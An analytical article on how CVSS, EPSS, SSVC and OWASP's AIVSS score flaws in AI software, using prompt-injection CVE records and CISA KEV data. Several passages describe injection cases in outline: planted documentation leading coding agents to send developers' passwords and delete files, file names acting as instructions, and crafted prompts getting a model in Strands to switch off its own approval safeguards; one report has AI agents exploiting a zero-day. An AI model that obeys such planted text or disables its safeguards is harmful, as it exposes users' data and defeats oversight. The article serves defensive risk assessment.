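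The Privileges Required rating also depends on who can put text in front of the model. The GitLab attacker needs an account on the company's GitLab. The attacker in Vikunja, a task manager with a helper for coding agents, must be a project member who can edit tasks. Low is right for both. For nnU-Net, GitHub chose None even though the attacker needs a GitHub account. Anyone can open one for free, so the requirement excludes nobody, but it is still an account if the metric is read literally. Choosing Low would reduce the score from 7.2 to 6.4.

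Privileges Required is harder to score for a library, because a library has no users of its own. Amazon chose None for Strands because a developer might build a public chatbot with it. If another developer uses it in a tool for ten employees, the attacker may need a company login, unless the tool also reads email from outside the company.

### Where does the agent end?

An agent's owner may connect it to a mailbox, a folder of files and several company tools, and an analyst then has to decide which of these belong to the vulnerable system and which are subsequent systems. In the CWE-1427 records, analysts have mostly avoided the question by recording no harm beyond the vulnerable system.

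| Vector in the record | Records | Count harm to other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0, with or without 3.1 | 13 | 1 |
| Version 3.1 only | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 2 |

The two exceptions are nnU-Net, which has a changed scope, and Context7, a service that gives coding agents documentation about software libraries. The table leaves out the two OpenHuman flaws listed on vuln.today, which also have a changed scope, because the site doesn't show their full vectors.

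It is sometimes right to record no harm outside the vulnerable system. If an agent runs commands on the machine where it is installed, that machine can reasonably count as part of the vulnerable system. Mail held by Google and messages held by Slack are harder to include, because other companies control access to them. LangAlpha falls between these cases. An attacker could run code only inside its sandbox, but could steal stored secrets from there. VulnCheck recorded full harm to LangAlpha and none to the systems those secrets give access to. Analysts treated the provider keys in LiteLLM the same way.

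Counting harm to other systems as well as the vulnerable one can raise a score considerably. MoviePilot's CVSS 4.0 score would rise from 8.7 to 9.4 if the attacker could also do full harm to other systems. But the score falls if an analyst counts the harm against other systems instead of the vulnerable one, as happened with Context7.

In CVE-2026-75130, an attacker could add instructions to the documentation that Context7 served. A coding agent that asked for the documentation could then send the developer's passwords to the attacker and delete files. VulnCheck reasoned that Context7 itself suffers no harm and that all the damage occurs on the developer's machine. This follows FIRST's definitions. Both of its vectors describe a low-complexity network attack that needs an ordinary account and some action by the victim (Passive in version 4.0). They record the harm differently:

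- Version 3.1: a changed scope, with High harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which scores 9.0
- Version 4.0: no harm to Context7 and High harm of all three kinds to subsequent systems, which scores 6.4

The flaw is Critical under one version but Medium under version 4.0, which puts a flaw that does no harm to the vulnerable system into a much lower-scoring set. If the same mistake were in the coding agent itself, and the developer's loss of the same passwords and files counted as harm to the vulnerable system, the version 4.0 score would be 8.6.

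This is a serious problem for agent software because the component that passes on the attacker's text is often different from the one that acts on it. A document store, an MCP server or a task manager can work as designed while another company's agent causes the damage.

Scorers also disagree about the amount of harm. Windsurf and Eclipse Theia, two programs for writing software with an AI assistant, both let a file's name act as an instruction to the model. Their CVSS 4.0 vectors differ only in harm to the vulnerable system, which is rated Low for Windsurf and High for Theia, giving scores of 4.6 and 8.4. The Windsurf record describes only the model following the instructions, while the Theia record also describes how other features of the program could then be used to steal data or run commands.

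VulnCheck's scores vary just as much. It scored CVE-2026-123498, a flaw in Vikunja, only 2.1 under version 4.0, with high complexity and low harm, even though it notes in the record that a coding agent could run commands. It scored Vibe-Trading 8.7 for an injection that also leads an agent to run commands. The developer's own coding agent may limit the damage in Vikunja's case, but VulnCheck doesn't mention this in the record.

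CISA's own ratings of a flaw can seem inconsistent. Salesforce published four prompt injection flaws without scores, and CISA added the scores. Two of the flaws allow code injection, and CISA's SSVC assessment rates their technical impact as total. But its CVSS vectors for the same two list low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability, which gives a score of 6.5. High impact on all three would give 9.8.

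### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the best-known prompt injection flaw, isn't labeled CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection, so a search for that category would miss it. The flaw let an attacker obtain information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as CWE-74, for injection in general, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as CWE-77, for command injection.

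Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's CVSS version 3.1 vector, which scores 9.3. The vector describes an attack over the network that needs no privileges and causes High harm to confidentiality, Low harm to integrity and none to availability.

Microsoft chose the more severe rating on most of the difficult questions. It rated attack complexity Low despite the model's unpredictability, and it recorded no user interaction, although people normally use Copilot by asking it for something. It also marked the scope as changed, which treats the data Copilot can reach as outside Copilot's own boundary. Changing either the user interaction or the scope rating would lower the score to 8.2, and changing both would lower it to 7.1. An analyst who agreed with Microsoft on user interaction but treated Copilot and its data as one system, and counted only the disclosure, would score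 the flaw 7.5.

CISA lists the attack as automatable with total technical impact, which supports Microsoft's view. By contrast, it lists the attacks in 18 of the 24 CWE-1427 records as not automatable.

Microsoft hasn't scored all Copilot leaks this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) have the same one-line description, an information disclosure flaw in Copilot's BizChat, but the first has a score of 8.2 and the second 6.5. Customers can't tell from the descriptions why the first scored higher. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a separate flaw that let an attacker obtain information through Copilot in Word, with a score of 9.3, the same as EchoLeak's.

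### Scoring by the effect

One reply is that analysts can score what a prompt injection achieves instead of the injection itself. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty company Intigriti, gives the example of a customer service chatbot that can look up orders. If a prompt injection makes it return another customer's order, the company has lost confidential data and CVSS applies as usual. Under version 3.1, the flaw would score 7.5 if anyone can use the chatbot and choose whose orders to read, or 5.3 if they get only scraps that they can't choose.

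If the chatbot produces hateful language instead, nobody has read or changed protected data or stopped the service, so the impact is zero and the CVSS score would be too. Barlow recommends that companies rate such behaviour on their own scale, based on the harm they most fear. Intigriti sells help with designing these scales, but the distinction is sound, and the CVE Program also separates flaws from mere bad behaviour.

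The CWE-1427 records show that scoring by effect can work. Under CVSS 3.1, VulnCheck scored an injection that revealed a chatbot's hidden instructions at 4.3, Amazon scored one that revealed cloud credentials at 6.5, and VulnCheck scored several that ran commands at 8.8. The order is sensible and comes almost entirely from the harm metrics.

The effect of an attack through the model often depends on what someone else has connected to the model. MITRE's description of the weakness, which *CWE-1427* reproduces, calls the consequences "entirely contextual". The maker of a complete product such as MoviePilot knows which tools its agent has, but the maker of a library or an MCP server doesn't and has to assume a typical agent.

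Scoring by effect can also hide differences between agents. VulnCheck gave MoviePilot, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha identical vectors in both CVSS versions. Yet an attacker could run commands as root in Vibe-Trading, with an administrator's session in MoviePilot, and only inside a sandbox in LangAlpha. An earlier study by Bahar and Wazan found that CVSS 3.1 ratings vary too little across attacks on language models to tell the attacks apart.

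In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue that this results from scoring each attack in isolation. They modelled a healthcare assistant and drew a tree of possible attacks for each of three outcomes: manipulated medical guidance, leaked health records and loss of service. Each path starts with what the attacker must do first, such as taking over a user's session, and continues with the attack on the model. They gave each step a CVSS exploitability score, combined the scores along the path and based the harm on the outcome the path leads to. A prompt injection that needs a stolen session therefore rates differently from one that anyone can type into a public form.

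This is a good way for a company to assess its own assistant, because the company knows the tools and logins involved. It is less useful for a CVE record, which covers one flaw in one product. Many of the steps have no CVE, and Nagaraja and Bahsi had to make their own assumptions to score them.

### What CVSS could record, and what it can't

Some of these gaps come from how people use CVSS. Analysts can record harm to a connected mailbox in version 4.0, but only one of the 13 version 4.0 vectors under CWE-1427 includes any harm to other systems. They can also use the attack requirements metric to note that success depends on the model, but only four of the 13 vectors do so. None of the 13 uses a supplemental metric, although Automatable would at least show which attacks could spread to many agents without an attacker's attention. Better guidance for scorers could fix much of this without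 a new scoring system.

Other properties of these attacks have no place in CVSS.

An attack requirement is either present or absent, so an injection that works once in a hundred attempts gets the same value as one that works nine times in ten. A measured success rate would apply only to the models tested, and a new model could change it without any change to the product.

The CVSS User Interaction metric records whether a user has to take part in the attack, so an approval step before each command can affect the score. But CVSS doesn't record how much an agent can do before a person checks its work. An agent that makes one tool call and stops gets the same vector as one that runs all night, if the analyst judges the possible harm to be the same.

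CVSS would give the same score to a hidden instruction that works once as to one that keeps affecting an agent. Vikunja's helper loads project titles and task descriptions whenever a coding session starts, so an instruction placed there returns each time until someone deletes it. In the other OpenHuman flaw, CVE-2026-54140, text from a malicious tool server enters the model's input on every turn. An agent that saves what it reads to long-term memory could keep following an instruction after the original page is gone. The supplemental Recovery metric comes closest to measuring this persistence, but it doesn't affect the score.

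According to the CWE-1427 entry, a model often cannot distinguish malicious language in a prompt from legitimate instructions. A patch therefore usually limits what the model's output can do, and leaves the model as vulnerable to malicious prompts as before.

Such patches can still be effective. In CVE-2024-12911, which Ma and colleagues examined, an attacker could get LlamaIndex's model to write a database query that created files on the server. The developers made the database refuse that kind of operation, so the query fails even if the model writes it. When Ma and colleagues had an AI coding agent repair the same flaw, the agent instead blocked queries containing certain words, including harmless ones.

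A patch for one tool doesn't protect the others. Amazon fixed the approval step for system commands in Strands on about 3 August 2026, the one for Python code on about 25 August, and the masking of secrets on about 28 October. In each case, a crafted prompt could get the model to turn off a safeguard it should never have been able to control. Each flaw has its own CVE and score, and a scanner would have marked the library as fixed after each of the first two updates. In CVSS version 3.1, an official fix lowers the temporal score by 5%, whether it removes the cause or blocks only one way to exploit it.

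## Do the scores show which flaws attackers use?

Most AI flaws that attackers have exploited have high scores, but most flaws with high scores have no reported attacks. CVSS isn't meant to predict attacks. EPSS and SSVC help with that, and readers can check the scores against lists of known attacks.

### EPSS and SSVC

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, publishes a new estimate for each CVE every day. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on past attacks to identify features that exploited flaws tend to share. Its inputs include the flaw's age, its type, the product's maker, the CVSS metrics and whether exploit code is public.

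If the model works well, then within a month attackers will use about five of every 100 flaws that have an EPSS of 5%. The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it isn't the chance of an attack on one company's server. It also doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do.

SSVC, the decision tree that gives an action instead of a score, has five questions in CISA's version. CISA answers three of them itself and adds the answers to many CVE records:

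- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is exploit code at least public?
- Can attackers automate the whole attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the vulnerable software?

Each organisation answers the other two questions, which are how much its essential work depends on the affected system and how badly an attack could harm the public. The answers lead to one of four actions, from Track (fix the flaw on the usual schedule) to Act (fix it as soon as possible). Two companies with the same software can therefore reach different decisions about the same flaw.

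MITRE's *CVE-2026-9198*, a record for a flaw in Langflow, includes CISA's most urgent answer to each of its three questions: attackers are exploiting the flaw, they can automate the attack, and they gain total control. CISA dated that assessment 17 July 2026 but didn't add the flaw to its KEV catalog until 4 August. Either CISA knew of attacks 18 days before it listed the flaw, or it updated its answer on exploitation later without changing the date.

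CISA uses a similar method to set deadlines for US federal agencies. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the four questions in CISA's June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. None of the questions is about the CVSS score. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

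Flaws with nearly the same CVSS score can have very different EPSS scores. In August 2026 the security company Expel listed an EPSS of 8.02% for OpenClaw's malicious-link flaw (CVSS 8.8) and 83.01% for a LiteLLM flaw (CVSS 8.7). One likely reason is that the OpenClaw attack needs a victim to open a link or page. Another is that CISA had already confirmed attacks on the LiteLLM flaw.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

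VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Cornelißen. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that VulnCheck attributes most of the new flaws to researchers working with AI. VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws, which is longer than CISA's, had gained 1,363 entries in 2026. Dividing those 1,363 entries by the 100,222 CVEs gives the widely quoted exploitation rate of about 1.4%.

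Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* explains that VulnCheck calculates its ratio by dividing the number of flaws it newly lists as exploited in a period by the number of CVEs published in that period. The ratio for 2026 is therefore not the share of that year's flaws that attackers have used, because a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2026 counts towards the exploited flaws but not the published ones. The number of newly exploited flaws grew, but the number of CVEs grew faster, so the ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

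Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide the two numbers, because more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which increases the number of published flaws without changing what attackers do.

By the end of 2025, attackers had used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year, or about 1%, according to VulnCheck figures reported by CyberScoop. VulnCheck added 884 entries to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, so roughly half were for flaws published earlier. The 1% will grow as attackers use more of the 2025 flaws, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

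Flaws found with AI don't seem to be more dangerous than other flaws. Garrity counted 1,061 of them and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. Many of the flaws are recent, so this share may rise.

Severity labels don't help much in identifying which flaws attackers will use. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's threat researchers on Microsoft's October 2026 updates. The updates covered 1,415 flaws. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, and only one of the 1,415 had known attacks at the time. At most one of the 85 critical flaws was therefore known to be under attack, so the rating was a poor predictor of attacks, at least at first. Microsoft uses its own severity scale, so these figures don't test CVSS.

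Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it has a score. In the first half of 2026, 23.43% of the flaws VulnCheck listed as exploited had evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE was published. The median time from publication to listing was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

### AI software in the KEV catalog

CISA doesn't label AI software in its catalog, so the table may not include every AI product listed there. The EPSS values for Langflow and LiteLLM come from Expel and date from August 2026.

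| Flaw | Software | CVSS | EPSS | Disclosed | Listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Langflow | 9.8 | 100% | April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Langflow | – | 99.84% | – | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM | 9.3 | 89.42% | 20 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | 8.7 | 83.01% | – | June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Langflow | – | 17.35% | – | 4 August 2026 |
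| CVE-2025-62593 | Ray | 9.4 | 0.37% | 26 November 2025 | 17 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-64849 | MLflow | 9.3 | – | – | August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | LiteLLM | 8.8 | – | – | 2 September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-133968 | MONAI Label | – | – | – | 23 November 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow | 9.4 | 83.64% | – | – |

Most of the high EPSS values date from after CISA had listed the flaw, so they show that the model responds to attacks but not that it predicted them. The estimates also change over time. SARA's *CVE-2025-3248 on CISA KEV*, a page from a free lookup tool, gives 92.08% for the Langflow flaw that Expel lists at 100%.

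#### Langflow

Langflow has four of the ten entries. Expel traces Langflow's most serious flaws to the same failure: it runs code or workflows without properly checking who the caller is or what they may run. CVE-2025-3248 let anyone who could reach the server send it code to run. CVE-2025-34291 lets a malicious page take over a user's session if they visit it in the same browser while logged in to Langflow. spbavarva reports a CVSS score of 9.4 for this second flaw in *Langflow CVE-2025-34291 (CVSS 9.4) Added to CISA KEV Under Active Exploitation*.

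CISA's catalog doesn't include all the Langflow flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck puts real, vulnerable installations, called "canaries", online to watch for attacks. Garrity reports that attackers broke into Langflow canaries through CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. CISA had listed neither flaw when Garrity wrote.

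#### LiteLLM

The LiteLLM command injection flaw, CVE-2026-42271, is rated High (8.7) rather than Critical because the attacker needs an account. Any logged-in user could run commands on the server through a feature for testing MCP connections (The Hacker News, 2026).

But every LiteLLM version with the SQL injection flaw also had the command injection flaw, and the same update fixed both. An attacker who could change the database through the SQL injection might have been able to create the account needed for the command injection. If so, the login requirement that lowered the command injection's score gave these servers little protection.

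#### Ray

Ray spreads AI work across many machines, but developers also often run it on their own computers. According to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), versions before 2.52.0 tried to block commands from malicious websites by rejecting requests labeled as coming from a browser, but a web page can change that label. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) adds that the attack works through Firefox and Safari against a developer who visits a malicious site while running Ray.

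The Ray flaw was public for almost nine months before CISA listed it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI* reports that federal agencies then had three days, until 20 August, to fix it. Agencies had three weeks to fix the Langflow flaw that CISA listed in May 2025.

CraftedSignal's *Active Exploitation of Code Injection Vulnerability in Ray* (2026) gives the EPSS as 0.37%. The page still marks the flaw as absent from the KEV catalog, so the estimate probably predates the listing. It is the only value in the table that looks like a real forecast, and it gave little warning that attackers would use the flaw. One miss doesn't prove the model wrong, since an estimate of 0.37% means that nearly four of every 1,000 such flaws are expected to be exploited within a month. But a team that patched in order of EPSS would have left Ray until very late.

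Langflow's CVE-2025-34291 has the same CVSS score as the Ray flaw and also works through a victim's browser, yet its EPSS score is more than 200 times as high. If Langflow's EPSS score was calculated after attacks were reported, much of the difference reflects what was already known about each flaw.

#### Other tools

MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments and models, has a server-side request forgery flaw, according to thenote.app's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, has a path traversal flaw that CISA listed on 23 November, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents used this flaw as a zero-day, meaning before a fix was available, and gained full control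 of a machine. No published score could have warned MONAI Label's users before that attack.

The table lists no model servers, although flaws in vLLM and LMCache score as high as 10.0 and 9.8. Attackers may still reach a model server through the software it is built on. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA's additions on 2 September included a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that vLLM uses.

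### A Ray flaw that its makers disputed

An older Ray flaw, CVE-2023-48022, scores 9.8. The Ray interface that accepts code and runs it on a group of machines didn't require a login. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied that running submitted code is Ray's purpose and that operators must keep it on a trusted network. The CVE record therefore has a "disputed" tag.

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the flaw since at least September 2023. They had stolen credentials from AI companies' machines and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Many scanning tools omit disputed flaws, so a company with an exposed Ray cluster could get no warning from its scanner even though the flaw had a score of 9.8 in the CVE catalogue.

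Anyscale's argument was reasonable, because its tool is meant to run code. But the dispute was about who was at fault for the open port, and attackers could use the port regardless of who was at fault.

In November 2025, Oligo described a second attack campaign, in which the attackers used hijacked Ray clusters to find and infect others. Ray 2.52.0, released that month, added optional token authentication. Operators who don't turn it on still rely on network restrictions to keep strangers out.

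Scanners also miss undisputed flaws. Expel picked the riskiest flaws in ten AI products and checked whether three major scanners (Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7) had a test for each.

| Product | Flaws checked | Share of possible tests that existed |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 6 | 100% |
| Ollama | 3 | 100% |
| OpenClaw | 3 | 44% |
| Flowise | 3 | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 3 | 22% |

Three flaws and three scanners make nine possible tests, so OpenClaw's 44% means four existed. Expel looked at only one of Tenable's groups of AI tests and notes that other Tenable products cover some AI flaws, so real coverage may be better. But a high severity score doesn't help a company whose scanner never reports the flaw.

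### How many machines can attackers reach?

Researchers usually count exposed software by sending requests to public internet addresses and looking for replies that identify a product. Many products are easy to find because they use a standard port. Expel notes that the default port is 18789 for OpenClaw and 7860 for Gradio, a library for building web pages for AI models.

A count of exposed servers includes decoys set up by security researchers and can count one machine several times if it has several addresses. It misses installations on unusual ports. If the servers' replies don't reveal the software's version, the count shows how many machines are reachable but not how many have a particular flaw. Oligo put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000 in November 2025. The disputed Ray flaw is a missing login rather than a bug in certain versions, so the number at risk depends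 on how each operator has set up the network and the login.

A count of OpenClaw gateways exposed to the internet would miss many of the people at risk, because the malicious-link attack also works against gateways that aren't directly reachable from the internet. A similar count of Ray servers would miss developers who run Ray on a laptop.

GitHub stars don't show how many people have installed a project. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars by late April 2026, but a star is only a bookmark. Many people may have starred the project without installing it, and many users may not have a GitHub account.

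### Did high scores pick out the exploited flaws?

Seven of the ten flaws in the KEV table have a score. Five are Critical and two are High, and all score at least 8.7. Only 20% of the advisories in Shifat and colleagues' collection were Critical. Seven flaws picked at random from such a collection would include five or more Critical ones only about once in 200 tries.

So high scores are probably more common among exploited flaws than among AI flaws in general. This is expected, since attackers favour flaws that work over the internet, need no login and give full control, and CVSS gives such flaws high scores. But the seven flaws weren't independent choices. Three are in LiteLLM and two are in Langflow, and attackers who have learned how one product works are likely to try its other flaws.

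The table is weaker evidence about low scores. About 35% of the advisories in Shifat and colleagues' collection were Moderate or Low. If exploited flaws had the same proportion, a sample of seven would include no Moderate or Low flaws about 5% of the time. Minor flaws can also contribute to an attack without getting their own entry, for example by leaking a token needed to exploit another flaw.

The result also depends on which flaws CISA chooses to list. Its catalog gained 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). That is about a quarter as many as VulnCheck's list had gained by two weeks earlier. Of 61 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its canaries in the first half of the year, CISA had listed 12. The gap extends beyond AI software. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes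 more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in a medical records system, and none of the eight flaws was in CISA's catalog.

If CISA is more likely to list severe flaws, its catalog will make CVSS look like a better predictor than it is. Attackers may also have used flaws that the catalog doesn't list. VulnCheck's longer list would allow a better test. It gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, including 28 in AI systems, but Garrity doesn't give their scores.

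Most Critical flaws in AI software probably have no known attacks. Expel tracked more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and found what it calls exploit evidence for 4.2%, or about 53. It counts public exploit code and high EPSS values as evidence, so attackers may have used fewer than 53. If 20% of the 1,250 were Critical, or about 250, then about four in five Critical flaws would have no such evidence, even if all 53 were Critical.

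A team that relied on CVSS alone and promptly patched every Critical flaw would have fixed Ray's CVE-2025-62593 about nine months before CISA added it to KEV, while a team that waited for a KEV listing or a high EPSS score would probably still have been vulnerable. But for every useful patch like that one, the first team would have rushed out at least four others for flaws that attackers weren't known to be using.

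## Would a scoring system built for AI agents do better?

Several groups have proposed scores that reflect both what an agent can do and the flaws in its code. The most developed is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which raises a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score according to ten properties of the agent. The project's leader gives 19 March 2026 as the release date of version 0.8 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) said version 1.0 was expected in 2026, but 0.8 still seemed to be the latest version in early December.

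Two similar proposals rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards and normally don't get a CVE. Anthropic has drafted one, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the other, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### How AIVSS works

The assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
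|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can change things, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a database |
| Language | Accepts structured inputs only | Uses natural language to find and answer things | Natural language directly drives its actions |
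| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of account | Takes on other roles as it runs |
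| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The sum of the factors, which can't exceed 10, determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent's abilities fill. OWASP calls this increase the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

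AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if neither is known. The default is 0.97. OWASP set it so close to 1 because prompt injections are often plain text that anyone can copy, and because AI can quickly turn a description of a flaw into an attack.

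The mitigation factor is 1 (the default) for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection that the owner has tested and can enforce. The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the CVSS severity bands to rate it.

### One flaw in two programs

Suppose a library removes hidden text from web pages before a model reads them, but misses one kind, so a malicious page can pass instructions to the model. The library's maker scores the flaw 5.3 under CVSS 4.0 because the attack comes over the network, needs a user to open the page, and does Low harm to confidentiality and integrity. Two programs use the library: an assistant that only answers questions about web pages, and an agent that runs commands on a company's production server.

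| | Read-only assistant | Agent that runs commands |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 1 |
| **Factor sum** | 2 | 7.5 |
| AARS | 4.7 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.91 | 4.7 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.42 |
| CVSS + AARS | 5.3 + 0.91 = 6.21 | 5.3 + 3.42 = 8.72 |
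| **AIVSS, with a mitigation factor of 1** | 6.2 (Medium) | 8.7 (High) |

If the agent's owner could show partial protection, its score would fall to 7.2, and with strong protection it would fall to 5.8.

This result is desirable because a page that can mislead the assistant might take over the server through the agent, and the library's single CVSS base score can't reflect the difference.

The arithmetic is correct in all ten of OWASP's worked examples. In one, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each get 1, autonomy gets 0.5 and the other factors get 0, for a sum of 6.5. The AARS is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the CVSS score gives 7.08, which rounds to an AIVSS score of 7.1.

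However, the CVSS score in this example looks wrong. OWASP set User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but that metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the CVSS score is 6.3 and the AIVSS score is 8.6. Either way, AIVSS gives a High rating to inaccurate answers from an assistant whose value for tools is 0.

### What the formula does to the scores

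With no credit for mitigations, an AIVSS score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. For the agent that runs commands, the CVSS score gets about 27% of the weight and the 10 gets the rest, so a one-point difference between two CVSS scores becomes a difference of about a quarter of a point in AIVSS.

At the default settings, no flaw in that agent could rate below High, because even the lowest CVSS score above zero, 0.1, would become 7.3. Any flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more would be Critical. The scores in OWASP's ten examples also cluster near the top of the scale.

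| Band | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

AIVSS would give a security team that already has too many Critical flaws more of them, and wouldn't help much in deciding which to fix first. In OWASP's own examples, only one pair of flaws changes places and a tie between two others is broken, although OWASP writes that the increase in scores can "significantly reshuffle" the order. If the factors describe the agent, and the threat multiplier and mitigations are the same, flaws in one agent stay in the order that CVSS gave them. AIVSS can reorder flaws only between agents, or where assessors choose the factors separately for each flaw.

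The factors have little effect on a flaw that already scores close to 10. If the library's flaw had scored 9.3, raising any one factor from 0 to 1 would add less than 0.07. The assistant would get 9.4 and the agent 9.8, two scores that OWASP advises treating as equal. This is partly unavoidable on a scale that stops at 10, but it means AIVSS separates a harmless assistant from a powerful agent only when the flaw is less severe.

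All ten factors also have the same weight, so poor logs count as much as control of a database. If the agent's owner removes its tools and its ability to run code, and has a person approve everything it does, autonomy, tools and self-modification fall to 0. The score falls from 8.7 to 7.4, so the flaw is still rated High even though the agent can now do little harm.

The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. Strong protection multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so every flaw is rated Medium or Low, even one with a CVSS score of 10. The result can also fall below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor". OWASP says that 0.67 is a provisional value its contributors agreed on, and that it will adjust the value when companies report how well their protections work.

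OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so people shouldn't average them or assume that the difference between 5 and 6 is as large as the difference between 9 and 10. It advises using the severity band and ignoring differences within it. This is good advice, but the formula determines the band by subtracting, multiplying and adding values that are only ordered labels. The old objection to the arithmetic in CVSS 3.1 therefore applies to AIVSS as well.

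### Counting the same thing twice

CVSS 4.0 already has metrics for harm to subsequent systems. OWASP tells assessors to fill them in for everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, the tasks it delegates and its links to other agents. The tools, identity and multi-agent factors then raise the score again for the same reach.

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives instructions to an agent connected to a company's development tools. That connection counts once in the CVSS vector, as full harm to subsequent systems, and again in the tools and multi-agent factors, which are both 1. The two factors add only about 0.1 because the CVSS score is already 9.4. The double counting matters more when the CVSS score is lower.

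The environmental metrics of CVSS overlap with AIVSS too. The owner of the agent in the library example could use them to raise the harm to the vulnerable system from Low to High. The CVSS score would then rise from 5.3 to 8.7, the same score AIVSS gave. If the owner then put the 8.7 into the AIVSS formula, the result would be 9.6, because the ability to run commands would be counted twice.

The threat multiplier also duplicates a CVSS metric. If an assessor starts from a CVSS score that was already lowered because nobody has reported an attack, and then chooses a multiplier of 0.5, the same fact lowers the score twice.

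A model's unreliability can both lower and raise a vulnerability's score. In the example of the shifting goal, OWASP rated attack complexity as high, which lowers the CVSS score, partly because the attacker needs trial and error. It then set non-determinism to 1, which raises the AIVSS score, because the model's responses vary. Each choice makes some sense, since unpredictable behaviour can frustrate an attacker and can also get past a safeguard. But the two adjustments partly cancel out, and nobody has measured how large either should be.

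### Does AIVSS describe a flaw or a deployment?

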